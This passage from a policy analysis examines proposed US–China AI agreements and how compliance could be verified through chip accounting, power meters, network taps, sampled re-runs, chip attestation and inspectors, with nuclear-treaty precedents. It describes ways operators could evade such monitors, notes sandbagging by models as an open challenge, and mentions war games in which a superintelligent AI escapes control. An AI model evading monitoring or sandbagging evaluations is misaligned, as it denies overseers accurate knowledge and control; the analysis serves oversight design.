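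The real risk would probably vary, and might be high in the first years, when inspectors are still finding chips, and again whenever one country thinks it has pulled ahead. A deal can also be impaired without collapsing. The constant rate is still useful because it lets a planner compare the harms of a delay with its benefits.

If the 3 to 15 per cent refers only to governments adopting the plan, the chance that they adopt it and keep it working properly until 2040 is between about 1.5 and 7 per cent. The plan can still be worth recommending at those odds, because ITmedia reports that the authors put the probability of human extinction from AI at 10 to 30 per cent, and even a small chance of avoiding a danger of that size is worth some effort. But anyone who recommends a plan that will probably fail also has to account for what a failed attempt would leave behind.

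### Would the two governments sign?

Friedman mainly objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that this change is large. The scenario seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will have accepted that there is a race to superintelligence and that it cannot be separated from relations with China, but the reader says most politicians today treat AI and China as separate issues. The same reader asks why a frightened government would negotiate with Beijing when it could use its existing legal powers to take over the AI companies, which would be simpler and probably more popular.

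AI 2040: Plan A responds partly by stating the assumption openly. It asks critics to compare the plan with other existing plans, not with a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices. Kokotajlo told the Washington Post that an American president will one day panic about AI, and that he hopes ideas like Plan A will already be part of public debate by then. This is a good reason to have a plan written down, but it is weaker evidence that a president would choose this one, because a panicking president might just as well nationalise the companies or speed up the race.

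AI 2040: Plan A argues that China would have reason to accept a deal, rather than simply stipulating that it does. Chinese leaders have similar worries about the speed of change and cannot rule out a catastrophe. They are also behind, so an enforced tie would improve their position. But the United States would have to give up its lead. Showing that a deal is possible therefore requires a bargaining range, meaning a set of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. Whether one exists depends mostly on what American leaders believe. If they think the race will end in disaster whoever wins, almost any enforceable tie is better than winning. But there may be no terms they would accept, however good the inspections are, if they think they can win safely.

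Even if both governments wanted a deal, they would have to agree on how fast to raise the ceiling and how much compute and industrial growth each country may have. The reasons *Introducing Plan A* gives for wanting an agreement do not determine any of these terms.

Other countries have little say in the plan. The commentary describes the places that make the chips as American or Chinese territory or "client states kept on very short leashes", and assumes that their chipmakers will follow orders. Taiwan is the obvious difficulty, because the plan would let China, which claims the island, help audit TSMC's factories. Those factories give the United States a strong reason to care about Taiwan's security, and a Taiwanese government might well see China's involvement as a threat to its survival. The Netherlands, home of ASML, would have less to fear but could still object. Most other countries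 would join as observers with hardly any voting power, in return for data centres on their soil, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. According to *Introducing Plan A*, their participation "isn't strictly necessary" because they cannot do much with AI by themselves. That may be true of most countries, but the deal cannot control the supply of new chips without Taiwan.

The two main powers must also agree on what counts as a violation. Through monitoring, inspectors can learn that a Chinese company is training a large model in a declared data centre, but not whether the model will exceed the ceiling or whether a new training method is too dangerous to use. The plan gives the decision about training methods to the Consortium, the international body that most countries join by 2030. Under the arrangement described in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, companies may research new algorithms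 but must publish them, and the Consortium decides which ones nobody may run. Without an agreed standard, the two powers could see everything in each other's data centres and still disagree about whether either had broken the rules.

### What would a broken deal leave behind?

The most serious objection to the plan's design comes from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which argues that if the deal broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. By the mid-2030s, companies would own far more chips than they do today. They would also have a public library of algorithms that the Consortium had judged too dangerous, which a country that left the deal could start using almost at once. Because the plan spreads AI widely, more companies and countries could join the race.

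The weight of this objection depends on how dangerous the default path is. If a race today would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race later can hardly be worse. Forethought contrasts this with a case where a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent. In that case, a failed Plan A could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. AI 2040 expects an explosion by default, which is inconsistent with the second case. But its reported estimate of the risk of extinction, 10 to 30 per cent, is also far from near-certainty. That estimate and the 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years make the objection hard to dismiss.

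AI 2040: Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal fails, each side destroys the other's data centres, leaving little compute for a race. This works only if each government can act before the other gains much from breaking out of the deal, and is willing to attack another nuclear power's most valuable industry. It also makes the missing chips more important, because neither side can bomb a cluster it hasn't found. If both countries lost all their declared compute, a hidden 1.5 per cent could become the most powerful AI hardware in the world.

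*Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have substantial uncertainty. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* asked whether the team's model covers a secret group that switches to a brain-like design and leaps ahead. The reply was that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the leading projects use seem to have been rare, and that the plan gives no obvious reason to expect more of them.

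## What would a treaty have to verify, and which tools are ready?

The MIRI agreement and Plan A both need inspectors who can find out what a rival's chips are doing. An agreement of either kind would need evidence for four claims:

- The chips a country has declared are where it says they are.
- The country has no large site that it hasn't declared.
- A declared site runs only permitted work.
- The model a company puts into use is the one that evaluators tested.

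The main distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is between declared and undeclared computing. A monitor inside a declared data centre can produce detailed evidence about that data centre, but none about a site that inspectors don't know exists. It is also harder to prove that there are no secret sites than to prove that there is one, because a single photograph can prove that a site exists, while inspectors who have searched a hundred empty warehouses could still have missed a site elsewhere.

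The size of the hidden sites that inspectors must find depends on the treaty. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips used for several months. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, pessimistically assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would require inspectors to cover small sites too. The MIRI draft sets its limit at 16 H100s, and a method that reliably finds a site with 5,000 chips could easily miss a cluster of 20.

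Verification also cannot show that a rule is good. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors confirmed that a company trained its model with less compute than the limit, someone would still have to work out whether models below the limit are safe.

### Finding the chips

To account for chips, inspectors start with the number produced at the factory, use sales records to trace the chips to their buyers, and visit the buyers to count them. Any recorded chip that nobody can locate is a lead for investigators.

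Chip accounting misses chips that were smuggled under false papers or made in a secret factory. Plan A's estimate leaves 1.5 per cent of chips untraced, which would be 150,000 chips in a world stock of ten million. That many H100s, gathered in one place and run at half speed, could reach MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 operations in under four hours. Accounting also gives inspectors a list of who bought how much hardware, which companies regard as a commercial secret, and it could reveal where military data centres are.

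Governments can look for undeclared sites with satellites, which photograph new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and with infrared sensors, which detect waste heat. Harack and colleagues think these methods can show broadly what another state is doing, such as investing in computing and electricity. The other state doesn't have to agree, and it gives away little that a spy satellite couldn't already see. But heat looks the same whether the chips are training a language model or forecasting the weather, and a modest cluster inside an aluminium smelter would hardly change the smelter's appearance. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

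### Metering a declared site

Inspectors who know where a data centre is can attach power meters to its existing equipment. Training a model and running it for everyday use tend to draw power in different patterns, so the readings can suggest which is under way. Inspectors can also estimate how much electricity the operator's declared jobs should have used and compare the total with the meter reading. If the meter shows an unexplained surplus, the operator may be running jobs it did not declare.

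Power meter readings reveal less than almost any other evidence from inside the building, although they do show how busy a company is. The expected reading is hard to calculate, so an operator could falsely declare that its chips ran inefficiently and use the spare power for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable efficiency, and the resulting power use, among the unsolved research problems.

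A network tap is a device on a cable that records the data passing through it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The procedure has four steps:

1. The taps compute hashes of all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
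2. The hashes commit the operator to a record, while the data itself stays private.
3. Later, an auditor picks some of the hashes and demands the data behind them.
4. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, which confirms that it matches the hash and checks whether the work complied with the agreement.

The operator cannot invent an innocent record afterwards, because its hash would not match. Inspectors can also add taps to existing data centres. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) describes placing them at different levels of the network, including between machines inside the building. The taps miss anything that leaves by another route, such as a disk that someone carries out. An earlier version of the proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), excludes undeclared compute entirely.

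An operator could also do forbidden work and store the result in the machines' memory until it had a chance to use it. To prevent this, inspectors could require the operator to wipe all memory at intervals and prove that it had done so. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, which reports the engineering firm's first experiments with Nvidia's H200 chips, estimates that a wipe would take about 24 hours on a newer GB200 system, mostly because writing to disk is slow. Wiping everything except the disks would take about 43 minutes. A weekly wipe would therefore take up a seventh of the operator's computing time with disks and less than half a per cent without them, which gives designers a strong reason to keep disks out of the machines that need to be wiped.

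### Re-running a sample of the work

The most direct way to check a declared job is to repeat it. The verifier takes the recorded inputs, runs the declared program on them and compares the result with what the data centre produced. Repeating everything would require a second data centre of similar size, so the proposals rely on random samples.

Suppose an operator divides a month's computing into units, each of them a batch of answers or a step of training. It hides 100 forbidden units among the legitimate ones by giving them false descriptions. The verifier then re-runs each unit with a probability of 2 per cent. Any one forbidden unit has a 98 per cent chance of escaping, and the chance that all 100 escape is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

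1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

| Forbidden units | Chance of detection, 0.1% re-run | 2% re-run | 10% re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 18% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The number of legitimate units does not affect the chance of detection, so an operator cannot lower it by hiding the same 100 units in a busier data centre. Spot checks are good at catching a large training run, which takes many thousands of steps, but poor at catching a single short job that is harmful on its own.

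The 87 per cent figure also holds only if the operator commits to its records before it learns which units the verifier will choose, the records cover all the work, and the verifier recognises a forbidden unit after re-running it. If the verifier recognises only half of the forbidden units it re-runs, the chance of detection falls to 63 per cent.

Recognition is difficult partly because two honest runs of the same program may not match. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, which can vary between runs. A verifier who tolerates small differences may miss some cheating. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, solves part of the problem with a method that keeps the order of addition the same. The project has also simulated a device that runs one covert training step in each reporting period. The verifier had roughly a 46 per cent chance of catching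 it in a single period and more than a 99.7 per cent chance over ten. The activity records were synthetic, so the simulation is better evidence for the sampling arithmetic than for anyone's ability to recognise real training.

Re-running work puts more secrets at risk than metering does, because the checking machine needs the model, the code and perhaps users' private messages. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes doing the checking in air-gapped rooms, which have no outside network connection. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum product in which devices outside the chips collect the evidence and a separate cluster checks it, with a limit on the data that may leave that cluster.

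If outgoing data were limited to 1,000 bits per second, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take about 250 years to leak. A one-page description of a valuable new algorithm, at around 16,000 bits, could leak in 16 seconds. Such a limit is therefore good protection against theft of the model but very weak protection for the ideas behind it.

### Relying on the chips

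A chip could instead report its own activity. Some AI chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. They also have Confidential Computing, which isolates a job from the rest of the machine and can produce a signed statement about what is running. Future versions might log enough of a chip's activity for inspectors to check it later. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could ultimately have the smallest margin of error of any method.

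These features could also show that a company is using the model that evaluators tested. The evaluators would record a hash of the model's weights, and the chip would later sign a statement that the model in its memory has the same hash. Further training would change the weights and so the hash. A matching hash would not show that the evaluation was sound, and the software around the model might give it abilities that the evaluation did not cover. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, among the open challenges.

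The main difficulty is trust. If an American company designed the chip, Chinese inspectors have to consider that the chip might report false data to benefit its makers or send them Chinese secrets. Baker and colleagues call for a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches a published design, and for openly published security hardware that leading chipmakers would adopt. These measures require a new generation of chips, and owners might have to replace insecure ones. Devices outside the chip avoid some of this delay because engineers can add them to hardware already in use.

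### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Human inspectors can count servers, check seals and look for a cable that bypasses a tap, but they cannot see what the servers are computing. An inspector with technical knowledge may also learn a good deal about a company's methods from the layout of its equipment. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes a software alternative in its August 2026 report on automated AI R&D. A trusted AI system would read the sensitive material, give only the necessary answer, such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory wiped. Both sides would have to trust the AI inspector, which raises many of the same problems as trusting a chip.

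Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies as three separate layers of verification. All three rely on evidence from people, and in principle all can expose hidden sites as well as forbidden work at declared ones. They need no new technology, so governments could start using them with relatively little preparation.

It is unclear how well whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering work. A secret project with 30 loyal staff is much less likely to produce a whistleblower than one with 3,000. Interviews may reveal inconsistent stories, but their value depends on how well accomplices lie. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them for other purposes. Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's consent, but a third country may find their claims hard to check because they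 will often refuse to reveal their sources. A whistleblower may know far more than the treaty entitles anyone to learn, so Baker and colleagues want whistleblower reports to be private and narrow in scope.

Together with chip features, network taps and analog sensors such as power meters, these make up the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe. Each layer, if complete, is meant to verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. But a state that controls both the data centre and the lives of its staff could interfere with several layers at once. Baker and colleagues also warn that unrestrained verification could centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

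### How close are the tools?

Harack and colleagues compared what states could have verified when they wrote, in July 2025, with what would be possible after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips with another state | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
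| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A halt and a shared ceiling both require states to regulate computing in data centres. Harack and colleagues think "a few years" could be enough for that task if governments make serious efforts. One scheme would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified data centre where the parties could run confidential checks.

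Baker and colleagues, also writing in July 2025, are less specific about time. Drawing on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, they found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, and concluded that states could "eventually" verify compliance. But they expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a scientific advisory brief, is more optimistic. It lists five things that people can verify now or in the near future: the amount of compute, its division between training and use, the location of chips, the origin of training data and compliance with safety evaluations. That is more plausible for a cooperative company than for a state that is trying to cheat.

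*Introducing Plan A* gives the shortest estimate, one to two years for the monitoring equipment. Its writer had recently recommended grants to organisations building the technology, which suggests some knowledge of the field and perhaps a reason for optimism. Amodo Design's status report on the work that Plan A's approach requires is less encouraging. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the report finds significant progress on the algorithms for re-running work, but grades four practical tasks as not on track: securing the machines that do the checking, reporting results, verifying the installation of the taps, and physical security with audits. Hostile testing of the method had not started. The summary in *Fides* indicates that most of the report's 17 areas of work were either not started or not on track.

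According to IFP, one reason for the slow progress is that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May that drew over 100 researchers and engineers, but it covered the broader question of how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about any kind of AI system, and many people who attend a workshop do not work on its topic full time.

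Much of the disagreement arises because Harack and colleagues estimate how long the work would take with serious effort, while IFP describes how much effort there has been so far. A field of 50 people is probably smaller than Harack and colleagues had in mind, so most of their "few years" of work probably still lies ahead. If serious work started in January 2027 and took two to five years, the tools would be ready between 2029 and 2032. Each year that governments waited would delay the tools by another year.

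The estimates also differ in what they count as ready. A working prototype might take one or two years, but a treaty needs thousands of devices that both sides have inspected, installed and tried to break. Readiness also depends on the rule being verified, since it is simpler to show that a site only runs existing models than to show that a permitted training run uses only approved methods. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, with rapid algorithmic progress and treaties that cover secret military uses, so the tools for a narrower agreement might be ready sooner.

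### The 2026 pilots

Two small pilots have begun to test whole systems instead of separate parts. Amodo Design is building one that re-runs work from a rack of H200s. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a published method for checking a model's output even when two runs do not match exactly. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes this work and related projects on power analysis and tap design, but gives no detection rates. The clearest numbers from the firm's experiments so far are the memory-wipe estimates.

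Lucid Computing, a start-up, is putting monitoring equipment on two servers that carry live work, with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute in Europe. Over 18 months, the project will test claims about where the computing happens, what it is for and which model is loaded. A separate device starts before the server, checks the server's firmware and signs its power readings. The chips' security features report the loaded model, and special network equipment records and limits traffic without keeping its contents. Another machine compares this evidence with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt.

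The host institute controls the hostile testing and writes the attack plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. The planned attacks include false power readings, forged statements from the chips, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Lucid has promised to publish the results, even if they are bad, under rules agreed before testing begins. Its announcement contains no results.

This arrangement avoids the problem of a manufacturer's staff testing their own monitor. Lucid's targets are also specific enough for an outsider to check, though some would prove more than others. One target is to fix every vulnerability that the testers rate as high or critical. A system that met this target would still need another round of attacks, since a repair can fail or create a new weakness.

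Another target is to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. An error of that size is less than two chips' worth of work on 16 chips, but 10,000 chips' worth at a site with 100,000 H100s. If the operator could exploit all of it, those 10,000 chips running at half speed could complete a training run at MIRI's Strict Threshold in a little over two days. Power readings of that quality would have to be combined with other evidence, as Lucid does. The company says that its system is not ready for a treaty, that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the system cannot detect undeclared hardware.

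### IFP's programme

IFP's report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Six of the report's 23 recommendations concern verification.

The first is an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No organisation is currently responsible for making sure these tools are ready if governments suddenly need them. The consortium would decide what the tools must be able to verify and by when, plan the work, and pay for some of it. It would also arrange shared hardware for experiments. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions, which is too much for most university groups but very little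 for a large AI company.

IFP also wants the consortium to offer prizes. Small ones would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as identifying the type of work from power readings. In a larger contest, each team would get a cluster of less than one megawatt and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams could win money by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. The contest would show whether monitors work against people who are trying hard to cheat, which a laboratory demonstration cannot. A monitor that passed might still fail against an intelligence agency, which would have far more money and time. IFP recommends bringing in intelligence agencies as attackers at the next stage, a pilot data centre that would run advanced AI work under full verification at a reasonable cost.

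Two science agencies would fund research that is too far from commercial use for companies to fund themselves. DARPA, which funds military technology, would build complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would support the underlying science. IFP's model is Project Vela, the American programme to monitor Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

Most of these recommendations are activities. The prize contest and the pilot data centre come closest to milestones, because they could end in a result that outsiders can judge. IFP leaves the dates to the consortium, so its programme does not yet have a critical path.

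The remaining recommendation is for intelligence agencies to learn where foreign rivals keep large amounts of compute and what they use it for. They would intercept communications, recruit informants, study satellite and infrared images, and track chips through the supply chain. IFP considers this necessary regardless of how the other tools develop, because monitoring one data centre does little good if a rival has a larger one it hasn't declared. It also expects the agencies to do much of the verification if governments make a deal before the technical tools are ready.

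## Must verification be ready before a treaty is signed?

IFP's last recommendation is meant to prepare for a deal that comes before the verification tools are finished. In most treaty roadmaps, engineers build the monitors and governments test them before anyone signs. If verification must be ready before an agreement, the years still needed to develop the tools will delay every later step. Signing first, if governments can do it, would let diplomats and engineers work at the same time and shorten the critical path.

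### Three orders

The usual argument for building verification first comes from nuclear arms control. According to IFP, parties often would not enter an agreement until they could verify it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same reasoning to military AI in 2021 and warned that without verification mechanisms "AI arms control will languish". In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, Tim Fist cites seismic monitoring as a technology that made a treaty possible. IFP also worries that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, so a plan to "pace" AI could end up pausing it.

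Others would sign a crude deal and refine it later. Aaron Scher of MIRI takes this position in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, where he accepts that some verification methods are uncertain but wants governments to pursue a treaty swiftly. The MIRI draft relies mostly on inspectors and intelligence agencies, which already exist. In the roughly 100 war games that Kokotajlo's group has run, players representing the United States and China quite often agree to unplug their data centres, usually after a superintelligent AI has already escaped control. War games are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that frightened leaders might make a deal before tamper-proof monitoring is ready.

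In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo accepts a criticism that Plan A concedes too much by assuming that the United States can't regulate AI until China does. He now leans towards a third order, in which the United States regulates at home first, sees what China does, and proposes a deal if China races ahead. He calls the details tentative. One early rule might require AI companies to spend at least 80 per cent of their compute on serving customers and at most 20 per cent on research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. IFP agrees that a government may be able to enforce domestic rules without new technology, because it can threaten companies with legal action.

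If the United States slowed down alone, it could lose its lead over China, which IFP puts at about eight months. If American progress fell to half speed and Chinese progress did not slow, the lead would last 16 months. If American progress slowed by only 25 per cent, it would last 32. Kokotajlo expects China to slow down too, because Chinese companies copy American ideas and train their models on the output of American ones. That would make the lead last longer, but the United States would still need a way to check whether China had matched its rules.

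### 1963: a ban on what outsiders could detect

The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* describes eight years of argument over whether a test ban should come before the controls to verify it. In 1956, the Soviet premier proposed an immediate ban without controls, arguing that other countries would detect any explosion. The United States doubted this and refused to agree to a ban first and add controls later. Experts from eight countries met in 1958 and designed a network of up to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. New American data then showed that the experts' methods for telling underground explosions from earthquakes worked less well than they had believed.

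By early 1963, the Soviet Union was willing to allow three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

Meanwhile, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had tried restraint without verification. All three stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

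In July 1963, negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty within ten days by leaving out underground tests. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where both sides agreed they could police a ban with their existing systems. Testing moved underground, where it continued intensively, as the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007). The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the Nuclear Museum's account quotes the judgement that it "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race".

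The treaty banned only the tests that existing tools could monitor. Monitoring capability can therefore explain why it left out underground tests, but a change in Soviet policy better explains why it came in 1963, because the Soviet Union had rejected a very similar proposal in 1962. This makes the treaty weaker evidence for building the tools first than it appears.

Unlike a nuclear test in the atmosphere, an AI training run does not spread debris across borders. An AI treaty limited to what outsiders can see would therefore cover the existence of large data centres but almost nothing about the work inside them.

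### 1974: a signature without ratification

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft, one of the negotiators, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that they wrote it in five weeks, in time for the US and Soviet leaders to sign it on 3 July 1974.

Scientists could estimate the size of a test from seismic waves, but the estimate depended on the rock, its water content and the waves' path to the sensor. The two countries therefore agreed to exchange data on their test sites and past explosions, but only after both had ratified the treaty. Newspaper columnists then began to publish leaked claims of Soviet cheating, which made ratification harder in Washington. Scientists couldn't refute the claims, because the same readings were consistent with explosions above and below the limit. The data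 exchange would have reduced this uncertainty, but it could not begin until the treaty was ratified.

In 1976, both countries said they would observe the limit anyway, and these pledges stood for 14 years without the verification that everyone considered essential. The limit was a real constraint, since at least 24 Soviet tests between 1972 and 1976 had exceeded it. Ifft says he still doesn't know whether the Soviet Union broke it afterwards. American and British seismologists disagreed for years about the size of Soviet tests until experts accepted that the lower British estimates were more accurate, so some of the alleged cheating may have been measurement error.

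The two governments resolved this by testing the measuring equipment together. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment at a summit in December 1987. A Soviet team measured an explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and an American team measured one in Kazakhstan in September. The method used a cable in a second hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it rose, and the wave's speed indicated the explosion's power. Negotiators completed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests under the new rules before the United States stopped testing in 1992.

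Governments can therefore sign a treaty, and even follow it, before verification works. But poor verification delayed ratification for 16 years and left neither side able to clear itself of suspicion.

An AI treaty might not survive such a delay. A kiloton meant the same in 1990 as in 1974, but a fixed FLOP limit would become much less effective within a few years as algorithms improved. The nuclear powers could also tolerate small mistakes, and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. But a single undeclared training run might produce the system that an AI treaty was meant to prevent.

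### 1972: a treaty with no inspectors

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention without verification and never added it, which shows the risk of signing first. Milton Leitenberg told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that Britain's draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both. American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept on-site checks, and the chief US negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement" (Cross, 2021).

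The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme violated the convention from 1975, when it took effect. A defector exposed the programme in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of security agreements, concludes that the lack of a verification protocol allowed such violations.

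The lack of inspections did not cause the expansion, which Soviet leaders had approved before the convention existed. But it may also have hurt the United States, which had ended its own programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the Soviets believed the American programme had never ended, and that this belief gave them a further reason to pursue their own. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped.

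Later attempts to add a verification protocol failed, which Daley attributes partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. The technology also made verification harder, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. A cluster of thousands of AI chips is much easier to find, so the comparison is too pessimistic for a limit on large training runs. It fits a ban on algorithm research better, because a small team can do such research with ordinary-looking equipment.

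### Why some weak systems improved

Baker (2023) finds in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Inspections under non-proliferation agreements began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country. Inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and governments made the system much stronger after Iraq nearly built a weapon despite the inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise inspected intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. Baker knows of no major failure in the strongest systems.

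Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that has the legal powers to expand quickly when political support arrives. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, had no inspectors to build on. Signing a treaty before verification is fully ready is thus more defensible if the first deal includes at least a few working inspections and a right to extend them. Signing early also assumes that the world can survive the early failures. The world found out about Iraq's programme before Iraq had a bomb, but it might not get a similar warning about a secret superintelligence project.

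Even excellent verification doesn't guarantee a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would extend the ban to underground tests, has a network of about 300 sensor stations. Scientists spent two decades jointly developing and testing ideas for the network, yet Baker described the treaty as not on track to enter into force. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) conclude from past successes and failures that arms control depends on both whether control is feasible and how much states want the weapon. Daley adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint between two states that have none. Nuclear rivals could sometimes accept parity, but a country that expects a permanent advantage from winning the AI race has little reason to do so.

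Better monitoring can make agreement harder. Jane Vaynman, in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), argues that every agreement with monitoring involves some trade-off between transparency and security. Daley thinks AI could worsen this trade-off, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also reveal a laboratory's research schedule from the same records. A state that fears this will share less data. Opponents of the treaty can then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

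Verification does not always have to be ready before a treaty is signed. It probably does for a treaty that makes fine distinctions between permitted and forbidden work, especially if legislators have to ratify it and each side expects the other to cheat.

### The circular dependency

Governments are most willing to fund verification when a deal looks likely, but that rarely happens until they have a way to verify it. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, says neither the United States nor China is willing to accept international limits with verification. It thinks a lasting system of AI governance may emerge only after a crisis. Neither government therefore has much reason to build monitors for a treaty it doesn't expect to sign. Cankaya reports that China has essentially no community working on verification for AI treaties. Without a way to verify compliance, a politician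 who wants a deal can't convincingly answer opponents who ask how anyone would catch cheaters.

Philanthropists could fund early work without waiting for either government, and IFP says its proposed consortium could begin as a purely philanthropic project. Donors might well be able to afford a prototype cluster, but the interview with Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware for Plan A in the single-digit billions. Donors also cannot make the Chinese government trust a monitor, even if it works. IFP expects government involvement to be crucial, partly because officials know which claims a treaty would need to verify and partly because AI companies may not cooperate closely without it.

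Verification tools that companies can sell might attract more money. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that chipmakers developed Confidential Computing for commercial reasons, and that it could already support some outside checks. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how two organisations can jointly inspect a program and run it on data that each keeps private from the other. Customers might also pay for proof of which model is answering them. But Harack warns that current versions of Confidential Computing were not designed to resist a great power. Customers will probably pay for protection against dishonest suppliers, but governments will have to pay for the extra protection needed against intelligence agencies.

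Agreements among companies would test verification tools under realistic conditions. IFP suggests that AI companies could prove to one another that they do not train on certain dangerous virology data, a precaution that may be too costly for one company to take alone. Within one country, a court could punish a company that lied, so monitors would not have to catch every violation. An agreement to slow down would be harder because competition law often forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they produce, and courts in one country have little power over companies in another.

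None of these measures has both governments attack the same device and accept the result. The 1988 experiment did something close to that, and the two countries had to agree only on a test. Daley proposes short rounds of joint AI testing, which could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. IFP would use the US–China dialogue to discuss which tools each side might accept. Governments can also prepare separately by tracking their own chips. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could leave China unable to locate some of its chips, and so unable to prove its compliance even if it wanted a deal.

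### Crude tools and blunt rules

The order also affects which rule a treaty can contain. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a limit *L*, and inspectors' estimates may be too high or too low by a factor of *k*. A run at the limit could produce a reading as low as *L/k*, so inspectors must investigate every reading above that. But a permitted run of *L/k*² could produce the same reading. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and a factor of 1.1, permitted runs could trigger an investigation from about 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP. With a factor of 10, they could do so from 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit. The parties must then inspect all those smaller runs by other means, ban them too, or accept that some violations will go undetected.

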